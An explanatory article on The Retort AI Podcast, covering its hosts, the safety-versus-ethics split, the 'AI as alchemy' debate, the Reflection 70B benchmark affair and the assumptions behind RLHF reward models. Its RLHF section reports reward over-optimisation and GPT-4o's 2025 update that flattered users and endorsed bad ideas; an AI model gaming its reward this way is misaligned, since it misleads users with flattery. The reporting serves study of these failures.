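# The Retort AI Podcast of Nathan Lambert and Thomas Krendl Gilbert

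## The hosts, the run of the show and its audience

*The Retort AI Podcast* is a conversation podcast about artificial intelligence hosted by Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains language models, and Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who studies AI as a social and political matter. They released a five-minute teaser and 37 full episodes between September 2023 and February 2025. A retort is both a sharp reply and the glass vessel in which alchemists distilled liquids, and the hosts' one-line description of the show begins with the word "distilling".

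Lambert explained why he started the podcast in a launch post on Interconnects, his newsletter about AI research. He saw a need for another AI podcast because some people sense that something strange is going on in the field but cannot name it and have nowhere to ask critical questions. He also wrote that powerful figures with agendas decades in the making increasingly led AI, and that other voices deserved a part in the story. The main goal was to "make sense of the chaos and charlatans", and the show would bring in new papers only when needed. Lambert also found these subjects harder to distil into concise writing than the technical trends he usually covered, and thought audio would suit them.

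The post announced episodes on the comparison of language models to the atomic bomb, the politics of training models with human feedback, and the "drama" of AI's arrival in public use. Another would cover where the field's two quarrelling camps, AI safety and AI ethics, were misleading people and where they should work together. The first full episode, "Alchemy, Oppenheimer, and the quest for AGI", came nine days after the teaser and began with the bomb. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a disputed term for AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks.

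### Between safety and ethics

Lambert wanted a place where nobody had to be "just on the side of safety or ethics". In AI research, "safety" and "ethics" had become the names of rival groups, though most people outside the field would take them to be much the same cause.

The safety camp mainly worries that very capable systems will escape human control or help somebody cause a catastrophe. Much of its technical work is on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people want and avoid what they would object to. The ethics camp focuses on harms that existing systems already cause, such as biased decisions, surveillance and badly paid data work, and on the power that AI gives to the companies that own it. Its members often object that talk of a future disaster draws money and attention away from people AI is hurting now, and that it flatters the companies by making their products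 sound powerful. Safety researchers answer that some failures of a far more capable system could be irreversible, so it would be too late to act once the damage was visible. Some people belong to both camps or to neither, and both camps want outsiders to be able to scrutinise the companies. But the camps developed with different funders and vocabularies, and they compete for the same lawmakers' attention.

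Six weeks into the run, in *Techno-optimism: Safety, Ethics, or Fascism?*, Lambert and Gilbert discussed the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, a call to build technology faster and to stop apologising for it. Their notes for the episode, dated 20 October 2023, present the manifesto as a third wave of thinking that opposes both the safety and ethics communities. The episode's title strongly suggests that they were suspicious of it. An episode of the podcast Clearer Thinking with the journalist Garrison Lovely also covered the three main sides in AI debates and why safety and ethics groups disagreed so often.

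The hosts returned to the quarrel in 2024 as one topic among several, and Lambert's notes for *The Retort AI Podcast* record no verdict for either camp. In the episode of 10 May, he marks a chapter called "The AI Safety vs. Ethics Debate", which lasts under three minutes and leads into a longer one on government as a "third entity". On 26 August the hosts gave "an update on AI Ethics vs. AI Safety" during a conversation about the moral grounds of what AI researchers build. Their links for that day include Jonathan Haidt's paper "The Emotional Dog and its Rational Tail", which argues that people mostly reach moral judgements by intuition and find the reasons afterwards, and an interview with Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk.

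The reading lists offer some further evidence that the hosts kept to their plan. For their review of 2024, published that December, they linked to two pieces that few people on either side would have put on the same short list: Miles Brundage's essay on leaving OpenAI, where he had worked on preparing for AGI, and "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", probably the best-known paper of the ethics camp.

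### The two hosts

The teaser credits for *The Retort AI Podcast* list Lambert as an "RLHF researcher" and Gilbert as an AI ethicist. The show therefore had a tie to AI ethics, at least by job title, and Gilbert had also worked in AI safety. In May 2021, *Thomas Krendl Gilbert on TalkRL*, from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), introduced him as one of the center's researchers. CHAI is an academic group at the University of California, Berkeley, that works on AI safety. In that earlier podcast appearance, he discussed the political economy of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and reward, and the development of AI for the public interest.

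Lambert and Gilbert both earned their doctorates at Berkeley. Gilbert talks about his in "Tom's Story: to get through grad school, become a sperm whale", an episode the hosts recovered from a batch of lost recordings and released on 26 January 2024. According to Lambert's notes, the episode covers how Gilbert's doctorate began in sociology and turned into one on AI, with comments on the state of the field and the wish to have an impact in it. By October 2023 Gilbert was at the New York Academy of Sciences.

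Lambert also came to AI indirectly. In *Farewell Ai2*, on Interconnects, he recalls arriving at Berkeley in August 2017 to study microelectromechanical systems, or chip-scale machines, and deciding that he should be working on AI. Two leading professors, Sergey Levine and Pieter Abbeel, declined to advise him. A postdoctoral researcher in Levine's group eventually took him on, and he finished in 2022. That May he joined Hugging Face, a company that hosts and shares AI models, where by his own account he wasted his time until ChatGPT appeared. He then wrote a blog post explaining RLHF that went viral, and the company had him build a team around the subject. He moved to the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, in October 2023, a month after the podcast began.

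In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers written by a language model, and a second model, the reward model, learns from those comparisons to give any text a single score. The language model is then trained further to produce answers that score well, which people would probably prefer. The technique matters to the podcast because it brings human judgement into a model's training, and because the two hosts had approached it from opposite directions, Lambert as an engineer and Gilbert as a critic. They had already written together about reinforcement learning, in papers from 2022 on and in a post for Interconnects. More methods are now used alongside RLHF than at that time. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) lists it as one of three ways of refining a model after its first training, along with imitation of good examples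 and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

Lambert's job at Ai2 is also relevant to what he said about the control of AI. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) sorts models by what their developers release. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model because its developer has published the weights, the numbers set during training. Examples are Alibaba's Qwen and the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek. A fully open model, such as Ai2's OLMo, also includes its training data and code, so other researchers can study how it was made or reproduce it. Lambert treats the difference as one of degree and places Nvidia's Nemotron models somewhere between the two, since Nvidia publishes much of their data but not all.

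A closed model stays on its owner's computers. People reach it only through a product, such as ChatGPT, or through a programming interface that lets their own software send it requests. They can test what it does but cannot examine its internal workings, and the owner can change or withdraw it.

For nearly the whole run of the podcast, Lambert worked for Ai2, which built fully open models. He did not hide this. The hosts spent much of the 2 February 2024 episode on the first OLMo, which Ai2 had just released and to which he had contributed. When he discussed open models, he had firsthand knowledge of the work and a stake in its success.

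### Thirty-seven episodes

The podcast directory PlayPodcasts lists episodes of The Retort AI Podcast (2023) from the teaser of 6 September 2023 to "Tom leaves stealth: Hortus AI" of 18 February 2025. The full episodes last between 34 and 64 minutes, and the first is the longest. Together they last about 29 hours.

| Period | Full episodes | Total length, in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| September to December 2023 | 13 | 650 |
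| January to March 2024 | 10 | 457 |
| April to June 2024 | 7 | 340 |
| July to September 2024 | 3 | 112 |
| October to December 2024 | 2 | 91 |
| January and February 2025 | 2 | 106 |

At first the hosts published weekly, with episodes on nine Fridays in a row from 15 September 2023 and on eight in a row from 5 January 2024. After June 2024 the gaps widened to several weeks. Lambert called the first gap "a somewhat unintended summer break", and nearly two months passed between the October 2024 episode and the December one. Three quarters of the episodes date from September 2023 to mid-May 2024, so the podcast is mostly a record of how AI looked to two informed people between the early excitement over ChatGPT and the spring of 2024.

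In a typical episode, the two hosts discuss the week's news and then turn to something older or stranger. After OpenAI showed a chat assistant with a flirtatious voice in May 2024, they brought in Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*. Their episode on California's AI bill that July included links to *Night Comes to the Cumberlands*, a history of the Appalachian coalfields, and to *Hillbilly Elegy*. After a crowd in San Francisco's Chinatown wrecked and burned a driverless Waymo taxi in February 2024, they made what Lambert called "a metaphor episode" about it. They asked how much the incident had to do with AI and compared it with the Bay Area's earlier experience with rental scooters. Sometimes they reacted to news live, as they did on 24 November 2023 to reports of a secret method called Q*, while OpenAI was in turmoil.

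The podcast was home-made. Gilbert once recorded an episode with his microphone at the wrong angle, and the July 2024 episode stops abruptly because Lambert's internet connection failed. Lambert's episode notes are also informal, ranging from two joking sentences to a full list of chapters with times. For the episode of 8 March 2024, he credits a software tool with part of the chapter list. The chapter titles are therefore good evidence of what the hosts discussed and when, but weaker evidence of their wording.

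Guests were rare, though the launch post had allowed for them. Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on Chinese technology and policy, is the only one named in the notes from November 2023 onwards, and no earlier title mentions a guest. He joined on 12 January 2024 for what Lambert called the show's "first cross over episode", titled "How the US could lose (and win!) against China in AI". In 56 minutes, the three discussed competition from France as well as China, and drew on the economist Albert Hirschman, who had written about trade as an instrument of national power. Lambert promised listeners "a real assessment" of where America's competition lay and, half joking, recommended the episode to "all good Patriots". He continued to work on the subject after the show ended.

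### Who listened

The size of the audience is unknown, since there are no public download figures or known YouTube view counts. In February 2026, *The Retort AI Podcast* had 4.7 stars out of 5 on its Apple page, from nine ratings. In the same month it had 26 subscribers and 179 plays on Castbox, a minor podcast app, but those numbers cover only Castbox users, and estimating the total audience from them would be guesswork. PodcastAI's listing showed the podcast in no charts in November 2025, but by then the hosts had published nothing for nine months.

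More is known about the audience the hosts hoped to reach. Lambert announced the show to readers of Interconnects, addressing "long-time followers and fans" who knew he had been planning a podcast, and offered it as a companion to his posts on what working in AI felt like. Those readers already knew something about the field, and the episodes assume this, moving from reward models to antitrust law without much explanation. Some listeners wrote in, and the episode of 31 May 2024, which Lambert called "a bit of a mailbag", includes reader feedback. The March 2024 notes mention a small giveaway. This suggests a modest and fairly expert following, though it could also fit a larger one.

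### After February 2025

In the last episode, Gilbert told Lambert about his new company, Hortus AI, which aims to make AI answerable to local communities. The episode's notes contain no farewell. The podcast directory PlayPodcasts describes the series as apparently "on hiatus or wound down", but neither host is known to have announced an end to the show or explained why new episodes stopped.

Lambert has continued podcasting. In *Podcast #21*, published on 2 December, he introduces a monthly Interconnects conversation with Florian Brand (Lambert, 2026). The arrangement seems newer than the episode number suggests, because he writes that the two are still getting "into the flow". The 50-minute episode, which has a transcript, covers a new open-weight model from Amazon, the gap between American open and closed models, and whether American data companies should sell to China. Its quick reactions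 to the news resemble those on *The Retort*, but its chapter list keeps much closer to model releases and trade policy.

He had also changed jobs. *Farewell Ai2*, online by the beginning of June 2026, announced that he was leaving the institute and intended to keep working for open models. By November he was executive director of Trillium Labs, which Lambert (2026) calls his "new post-training non-profit" in *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models*.

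## Is AI research a science or a kind of alchemy?

*As Above, So Below* (29 September 2023) returned to what Gilbert and Lambert called "the core of the podcast", the difference between empirical science, alchemy and magic. Their notes don't define these terms, but their interviews elsewhere make the distinction fairly clear. Empirical scientists propose explanations and test them in ways that other people can repeat. Alchemists get results, some of them valuable, without an accepted explanation of why their procedures work. Magic needs no explanation, because the audience takes the effect itself as proof of a power.

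The hosts were mainly asking whether "science" or "alchemy" better describes building AI. Whether AI systems can do science themselves, for instance in mathematics or biology, is a separate question.

### From Rahimi's speech to the podcast

The hosts' links for that episode included the speech that had made "alchemy" a contentious word in machine learning. Ali Rahimi of Google gave it in 2017 at NIPS (now NeurIPS), one of the field's leading conferences, where he and Benjamin Recht won the test-of-time award for an older paper that has lasted. Rahimi said that machine learning had "become alchemy", as Synced (2017) reported. Hutson's *Has Artificial Intelligence Become Alchemy?* summarises the complaint that researchers do not know why some algorithms work and others fail, and have no rigorous criteria for choosing between designs. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) likens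 this to cryptography before Claude Shannon and before Diffie and Hellman, when practice was well ahead of theory, a comparison that implies a field can outgrow alchemy.

In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, Facebook's Yann LeCun called the charge insulting and wrong. He argued that engineers have nearly always built things before anyone understood them. The telescope came before optics, and the steam engine came before thermodynamics. He also thought that insisting on theory had done damage. Researchers dropped neural networks for over ten years, even though they worked, in favour of methods with proofs, because nobody could guarantee that training a network would settle on a good solution. He compared this to looking for keys under a street light after losing them somewhere else.

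Gilbert meant "alchemy" more strongly than Rahimi had. In September 2023 he told VentureBeat that he used the word almost literally: "The people building it actually think that what they're doing is magical." He said they had very little evidence for treating intelligence as a single quantity that grows with data and computing power, and that they worked in secret and without peer review, as alchemists did. He worried most that AI builders were describing their work to lawmakers in metaphors about human intelligence, and that nobody could hold them to account for it.

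LeCun soon posted another defence of "bona fide engineering", though it was unclear whether he was answering Gilbert. Gilbert replied in a second VentureBeat article. He said engineers can rely on natural science to build a dam of any size, whereas large language models are "bigger than we know how to scientifically investigate". Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had cheerfully used the word "alchemy" in a talk that May to describe the process that turns data into a neural network.

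LeCun has the stronger argument on the history. James Watt improved the steam engine about half a century before Sadi Carnot laid the foundations of thermodynamics, so a lack of theory cannot by itself distinguish alchemy from engineering. *Perhaps AI Is Modern Alchemy. And That's Not a Bad Thing* adds that AI works, while alchemy was fairly useless in practice. But Gilbert never denied that AI works, and neither objection addresses the complaint about secrecy.

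Lambert gave different reasons in the Super Data Science Podcast's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF), with Dr. Nathan Lambert* (June 2024). He called alchemy more his co-host's favourite subject than his own, but agreed that the comparison was apt. A team might run ten experiments on models with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and then train one with 35 billion after "reading the tea leaves", without the infrastructure for thorough, properly randomised tests. Researchers also cannot easily interpret what happens inside a network, which makes hypotheses hard to test. More computing power and better tools would ease the problems Lambert described, but not those Gilbert raised.

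### The Manhattan Project comparison

Lambert and Gilbert discussed calls for a "Manhattan Project for AI" in their first full episode, *Alchemy, Oppenheimer, and the quest for AGI*, on 15 September 2023. The film *Oppenheimer* had come out that summer. In his companion post, *AI researchers' challenges*, Lambert accepts part of the analogy, writing that people expect changes of a similar magnitude from AI and that many researchers feel a similar call to join despite moral qualms.

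He thought the rest of the comparison was misleading. Once scientists had split the atom, physicists such as Oppenheimer immediately saw what the weapon would be, and the theory was developing alongside the technology. AI developers have no such target. Inspectors can detect radioactive material, but the computing behind a powerful model looks much like other computing, so a laboratory would struggle to prove that it was not building one. Many at the Manhattan Project were also driven by the belief that they would die if they failed, whereas many AI researchers are pressing for success "even though we may hurt ourselves".

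The comparison also shows a weakness in Gilbert's use of "alchemy". The Manhattan Project was extremely secret, but its physics was still science because the people inside could calculate what should happen and check one another's work. Secrecy does more harm where theory is thin and the main check is outsiders repeating the work. Lambert describes AI research this way, saying that other groups confirm an idea by trying it in their own papers and that this check weakens as companies publish less. People in closed laboratories estimated that most of their ideas took up to 18 months to reach open researchers.

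### Reflection 70B

On 13 September 2024 the hosts recapped "the legendary scam of Matt from IT department", evidently a joke about Matt Shumer. Shumer ran the startup HyperWrite and had just announced Reflection 70B as the world's top open-source model. The model was a version of Meta's Llama, trained further to check its own answers before giving them.

VentureBeat (2024) reported that Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, found on 7 September that the published model scored no better than the older Llama 3 on a test of general knowledge, and well below Llama 3.1. Shumer blamed a faulty upload and gave the testers private access to another copy. That copy did better, though not as well as he had claimed, and the testers could not confirm what they were testing. Shumer apologised on 10 September. A later VentureBeat (2024) article reported that in October Sahil Chaudhary, whose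 company had supplied the training data, released the data and code with a new set of scores.

| Test | Subject | Announced score (%) | Re-run score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | General knowledge | 89.9 | 90.94 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 55.3 | 55.6 |
| HumanEval | Programming | 91 | 89.02 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 79.7 | 70.8 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 99.2 | 95.22 |
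| IFEval | Following instructions | 90.13 | 87.63 |

Chaudhary blamed a bug in the evaluation code for the inflated mathematics scores. Some users suspected that the private service had passed on answers from Anthropic's Claude, which he denied. Sceptics replied that a month was long enough to train a new model to fit the story. Shumer conceded that Reflection "didn't achieve the benchmarks originally reported", according to The Decoder's *World's "best open-source model" falls short of promised performance* (2024).

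In one respect the field behaved like a science. Anyone could download the model, so outsiders caught the discrepancy within days, and the same testers got stuck only when Shumer put a copy behind a private connection. The affair is less relevant to alchemy in Rahimi's sense. Hutson rightly treats reproducibility as a separate problem, because a recipe can give the same result every time without anyone knowing why. The hosts concluded that publishing outcomes is not enough if the process stays hidden, and this still applies. In September 2026 OpenAI withdrew and republished the launch post for its closed model Astra, and Fortune (2026) found that the evaluation figures had changed, apparently in Astra's favour. OpenAI said it had withdrawn the post for unrelated reasons.

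### Kuhn's test

In *We ask again* (10 January 2025), Gilbert and Lambert asked whether AI is a science in Thomas Kuhn's sense. Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that a mature science has a paradigm, which is a body of theory, methods and model solutions that its community shares. Most researchers do "normal science" inside the paradigm. They solve puzzles, which are problems that the paradigm gives them good reason to think soluble. If they fail, colleagues blame them before they blame the theory. Results that persistently fail to fit the paradigm are anomalies, and when enough of them accumulate, the community may move to a new paradigm. Before a field has its first paradigm, rival schools argue over fundamentals.

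The hosts' notes record the question without an answer. A case for "no" can draw on what they said elsewhere:

1. A science in Kuhn's sense has a paradigm, which tells researchers what to expect.
2. AI researchers have no accepted theory of why their networks work, or of what intelligence is.
3. Without a theory they have no firm expectations, so no result can count as an anomaly.
4. AI therefore has no paradigm and is not yet a science.

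The third premise is the easiest to attack, because AI researchers do make numerical predictions, using formulas called scaling laws. A common form is L = L₀ + aC⁻ᵇ, where L is the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and C is the computing power used in training. Researchers estimate L₀, a and b from small models and then calculate the loss of a much larger one before they train it. If b were 0.05, ten times the computing power would cut the part of the loss above L₀ by about 11 per cent. A large difference between the predicted and actual loss would be an anomaly in Kuhn's sense.

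Predicting what a model will be able to do is harder. Lambert told the Super Data Science Podcast that tests exaggerate how suddenly new abilities appear in larger models. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a weak model scores about 25 per cent by guessing, so the graph looks flat during its early progress and then jumps. He cited a prize-winning paper by Rylan Schaeffer, though he suspected that some of the surprises were real. A scaling law also does not explain anything, and Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, notes that a lower loss need not make a model more valuable. Still, Kepler's laws of planetary motion were a contribution to science long before Newton explained them.

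A second objection is that AI has a paradigm without a theory. Kuhn emphasized exemplars, the solved problems that teach students how to approach new ones, and he thought scientists could share these without agreeing on how to interpret them. Benchmarks, the field's standard tests, might serve as AI's exemplars. In *Deep Research, information vs. insight, and the nature of science*, a post from early 2025, Lambert wrote that much of science is progress on a field's established problems, and that in AI these are the benchmarks. *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, a lecture in his RLHF Book course, describes every training decision as resting on benchmark numbers.

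Benchmarks make poor exemplars, though. A physics student learns a method by working through the pendulum problem, while a benchmark score only shows whether a model succeeded. Developers can also easily inflate scores by training on reworded test questions, as Nvidia's Jim Fan pointed out during the Reflection affair. Landmark systems with published methods fit Kuhn's idea better. A generation of researchers learned what a good solution looked like from AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012.

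Because it has such exemplars and working predictions, AI research looks a good deal like normal science, and the argument that it isn't a science fails as it stands. But for Kuhn, a scientific community judges its members' work. If the leading companies keep their best recipes secret, most of that community can't learn from those recipes or judge them. This is a more precise version of Gilbert's complaint.

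### Who gets the credit

The Nobel committees had by then honoured AI twice. In October 2024 John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton won the physics prize for foundational work on neural networks. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind shared the chemistry prize with David Baker, and their share was for AI that predicts protein structures. The chemistry prize was for a scientific use of AI, but the physics committee treated building neural networks as science in its own right.

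The hosts were uneasy about the Nobel prizes for Hinton and Hassabis. In the notes to "The Nobel Albatross", released on 11 October, Lambert asked what it meant for the two to carry added scientific weight, and wrote that it "feels like a sinking ship". According to the podcast's episode list, the hosts spent nearly eight minutes on who deserves credit for current AI. They linked to a post by Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who has long argued that the field overlooks earlier inventors, including him. A Nobel science prize can go to at most three people, which is a poor fit for a field where hundreds of people build a single model.

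### The doubts about AGI, and events since

The hosts were also sceptical about predictions of what AI would become. On 21 June 2024 they contrasted "the big two views of the AI future": Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for Apple's phones and computers, and "Situational Awareness", an essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. Aschenbrenner extrapolated from trends in computing power and algorithms to predict AGI by about 2027. He expected automated AI research to then lead to superintelligence, and foresaw a government project to control it. Lambert labelled this "Nationalistic AI doom prevention". Chapter titles such as "Hype vs. Reality" and "AI for Consumers, Not Conquerors" suggest that the hosts preferred Apple's view. Earlier that spring, they had also criticised the concept of AGI itself and how technology leaders used the term.

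Lambert expressed the doubt about AI's capability most sharply in *Deep Research, information vs. insight, and the nature of science*. He expected AI tools to speed up research enormously, but called them "not insight engines" and thought insight would never fundamentally drive the current wave.

In mathematics, that forecast has failed. In May 2026 an OpenAI model refuted a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős, in what Quanta Magazine (2026) calls the first historically significant proof from an AI model. On 6 October OpenAI released 372 results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that computers cannot efficiently improve on the standard approximate solutions to many optimisation problems unless P = NP. *The Mathocalypse*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), quotes his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the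 proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". In November Levent Alpöge announced that he had got Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of computer-checkable code (Aaronson, 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*).

Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, mocks sceptics who demand one more feat from AI and then demand another once AI achieves it. Lambert (2026) at least said publicly what would change his expectations. On 19 September, in *Where I stand on RSI*, he named "foundational, imagination-based AI breakthroughs". The Unique Games proof came 17 days later and is a fair candidate for one. But he had already treated mathematics as an exception, arguing that current methods solve problems people know how to state and generalise much less well where answers are harder to check.

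His argument is now mostly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems at an ever faster rate. In March 2026 he proposed "lossy self-improvement" instead, in which AI becomes central to AI development, but the research it can automate is too narrow, extra agents increasingly repeat one another's work, and computing power and company politics remain bottlenecks. He expects progress to look more linear than exponential. By September he thought that designing and running experiments could soon go ten times faster, but not forming hypotheses or building intuition. He added that much of science is communicating and setting standards with colleagues, which is close to Kuhn's view.

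In the best available measurement, the evaluation group METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved in a year by as much as would previously have taken two, and attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI help, with substantial uncertainty. This does not settle the matter, because both RSI and Lambert's alternative allow for one such doubling of pace and differ only over whether more doublings follow quickly. Aschenbrenner's date has not arrived either, though his essay looks far less like hype than it did in 2024. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) also points out that Anthropic, which commissioned the report, redacted the evidence METR found most useful. Gilbert had complained of the same habit three years earlier.

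AI's success in mathematics does not make the building of AI any more scientific. The proof checker Lean tests each step mechanically, so it can verify a proof even if no one can explain how the model found it. The day after OpenAI's release, Aaronson wrote that people seemed to have understood almost none of the proofs, and Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper impossible to read without AI help. At that point, mathematicians had many results and few explanations, much as Rahimi had said of machine learning. But they are better placed than Rahimi was, because a complete proof contains every step of the reasoning and people can work through it.

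## What training on human preferences assumes

No program can check whether advice is tactful or a joke is funny, so for qualities like these, developers ask people which of two answers they prefer and train the model on their choices. Lambert, Gilbert and Tom Zick, who was at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, set out what this procedure assumes in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*. They finished the paper in October 2023, during the podcast's first weeks.

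They thought outsiders should be inspecting reward models, which turn human judgements into a score that the chatbot is trained to increase. Companies rarely released these models or tested them rigorously, and hackers at public events were attacking finished chatbots instead.

### Costs, rewards and preferences

The paper traces RLHF to three ideas with separate histories. Costs come from control engineering, where an engineer writes down a quantity to keep small, such as the energy a motor uses, and can often calculate the best achievable result. Rewards come from the psychology of animal learning, where they indicate how good an action was. A reinforcement learning system tries to collect as much reward as it can over time. Preferences come from philosophy and economics. A person's preferences are their ranking of options, which can change with their mood or the other options on offer.

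A cost function can be turned into a reward function by changing its sign, but a preference is harder to convert because a person who prefers tea to coffee has not said by how much. RLHF converts preferences into rewards anyway, then applies methods designed for problems with a clear definition of success. Lambert and colleagues saw the main risk in moving these methods from control to language. They listed four assumptions stated explicitly in the academic literature and six presumptions that practitioners adopt without stating them.

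The most basic assumption is that people have preferences at all. Some economists, however, regard a "preference" as a researcher's tool that indirectly captures habits, duties and legal constraints. The recorded choice is the same whether a paid worker rejects a rude answer because they dislike rudeness or because they are following the employer's instructions.

RLHF also requires that preferences can be measured. Albert Hirschman, the economist whom the hosts later discussed with Jordan Schneider, pointed out that people have preferences about their own preferences. A smoker may want a cigarette but wish they didn't. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a person whose choices are consistent in certain ways acts as if maximising a numerical utility, and their theorem is the usual justification for putting numbers on preferences. Real choices often break those conditions. They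 shift over time, and even the layout of a screen can affect them.

Practitioners assume that people's choices between two responses are an adequate basis for inferring human values. But offering a third option might change the result, and judging hundreds of pairs in a row may change the judge's taste.

Merging different people's preferences into one score is the most doubtful step. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that with three or more options, no method of combining individual rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable fairness conditions. John Harsanyi proposed avoiding this problem by comparing how much each option matters to each person. RLHF workers normally report only which answer they prefer, so developers lack the information for that comparison.

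### How a reward model learns

The training usually goes like this:

1. Developers collect prompts and have a language model write two or more answers to each.
2. Workers pick the better answer, following written instructions about what to value. If they rate several answers, developers often reduce the ratings to pairs of "chosen" and "rejected" answers, which discards the size of the difference.
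3. Engineers take a language model and add a small output layer, so that it produces a single number for any text.
4. They train this reward model to give chosen answers higher scores than rejected ones.
5. The original language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model towards higher scores.

In the fourth step, engineers try to minimise a loss, which is large when the reward model disagrees with the worker:

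loss = log(1 + exp(r_rejected − r_chosen))

Here r is the score of each answer and log is the natural logarithm. Suppose the reward model gives one answer a score of 2 and the other a score of 1. If the worker preferred the higher-scoring answer, the loss is log(1 + e⁻¹), or 0.31. If the worker preferred the lower-scoring answer, the loss is log(1 + e), or 1.31, and training raises that answer's score relative to the other's. The 2023 paper prints the two scores in reverse, evidently by mistake. That order would train the model to favour rejected answers. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) has the scores in the right order.

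The formula comes from a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It converts the gap between two answers' scores into the probability that a person will choose the first answer, 1/(1 + exp(−gap)). A gap of 1 gives a probability of 73 per cent. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding ten to every score would not change it.

### What merging hides

Suppose 60 of 100 people prefer answer A to answer B. The gap in reward that best fits their choices is ln(60/40), or 0.41, whether all 100 were nearly indifferent and leaned slightly towards A, or 60 firmly wanted A and 40 found it offensive. The reward model can separate the two groups only if something in the prompt indicates which group the user belongs to.

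The next stage of training can almost eliminate the answer that the minority prefers. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward when the language model drifts from its original behaviour, and they set the penalty's weight, β. At the mathematical optimum, training multiplies the odds of A over B by exp(gap/β), where the gap is the difference between their rewards. If the model started out giving A and B equally often and β is 1, it will end up giving A 60 per cent of the time, the same rate at which people chose it. If β is 0.1, the odds become about 58 to 1, and the model will give A 98 per cent of the time. An engineer might choose the lower value only because it gives better results on average.

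With three answers, the scores can fail even to summarize people's preferences. If three equal groups rank the answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The best-fitting scores are all equal, so the reward model wrongly predicts an even split on every pair.

It is hard to know how often real data look like this. Lambert and colleagues cite earlier work in which reward models agreed with people on roughly 60 to 75 per cent of comparisons. Careless workers and bad models could account for many of the mismatches, but so could honest disagreement. Developers who treat every mismatch as noise will not learn which it was.

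### The case for a merely useful score

An engineer can reply that none of this matters much, because a reward model only has to be a useful training target and need not represent human values. Schools use exam marks without believing that they measure a child's mind. RLHF also made chatbots more helpful.

The paper grants much of this. It uses the name "reward model" because the term describes a target for optimisation "rather than an accurate representation of human values", and it calls RLHF a powerful way to make language models easier to use and more effective. The reply therefore answers the more philosophical objections, because a developer doesn't need to settle whether preferences exist before using people's choices to improve a chatbot.

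But somebody has to decide what counts as useful and for whom. The paper says the field judges a reward model by how well it serves the downstream task, which leaves that decision to whoever defines the task. A target can also stop being useful when a system is optimized for it too heavily. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton showed in 2022 that beyond a certain point, further training raises the reward model's score while the answers get worse.

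Lambert treats the April 2025 failure of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, as a case of this over-optimisation. After an update, the model began to flatter users and endorse bad ideas. OpenAI later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. The ratings were real user preferences, so collecting more of them would not have helped. The engineer can still point out that OpenAI recognised the problem and withdrew the update within days without a theory of preference.

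### What became of the remedies

Lambert and colleagues wanted developers to release more reward models and to test them directly. Testers would use controlled examples in which one text was clearly better, and compare the scores of potentially harmful texts with those of neutral ones. They would also look for odd strings of text that received extreme scores, since a language model might learn to exploit them. Developers would state what a reward model should and should not encode, even if this reduced performance somewhat, and tell users which preferences a chatbot was meant to follow.

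In March 2024 Lambert and colleagues released *RewardBench*, a public set of prompts for testing reward models. The prompts cover chat, reasoning and safety, and each comes with a chosen and a rejected answer. A reward model passes an item if it scores the chosen answer higher. The results showed differences in how readily reward models favoured refusals, as well as weaknesses in reasoning and in following instructions. A public leaderboard let anyone compare models that had previously received little outside scrutiny.

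*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), with Lambert as senior author, followed in June 2025 as a harder version of the test. It used new prompts written by people, and models scored about 20 points lower on average than on the original. Scores on the new test correlated well with how useful a reward model was in practice. But Malik and colleagues acknowledged that better evaluation had not made reward models correspondingly more effective, and that simpler methods reportedly worked better in many cases.

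Those simpler methods include direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Removing a training step leaves fewer places for things to go wrong, but it also removes the reward model, which is the most obvious thing to audit. The 2023 paper had anticipated this difficulty.

Both benchmarks measure accuracy, and every item needs an answer that the benchmark's makers consider better. This makes them good at catching a reward model that prefers faulty code, but poorly suited to the 60–40 case, in which neither answer is correct. A leaderboard cannot replace the proposal to specify what a reward model should encode, which was aimed at that case.

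Lambert began the textbook in May 2024 and added a chapter on preferences that December. The book includes the critique in a reworked version of the 2023 paper and lists open questions about preference data.

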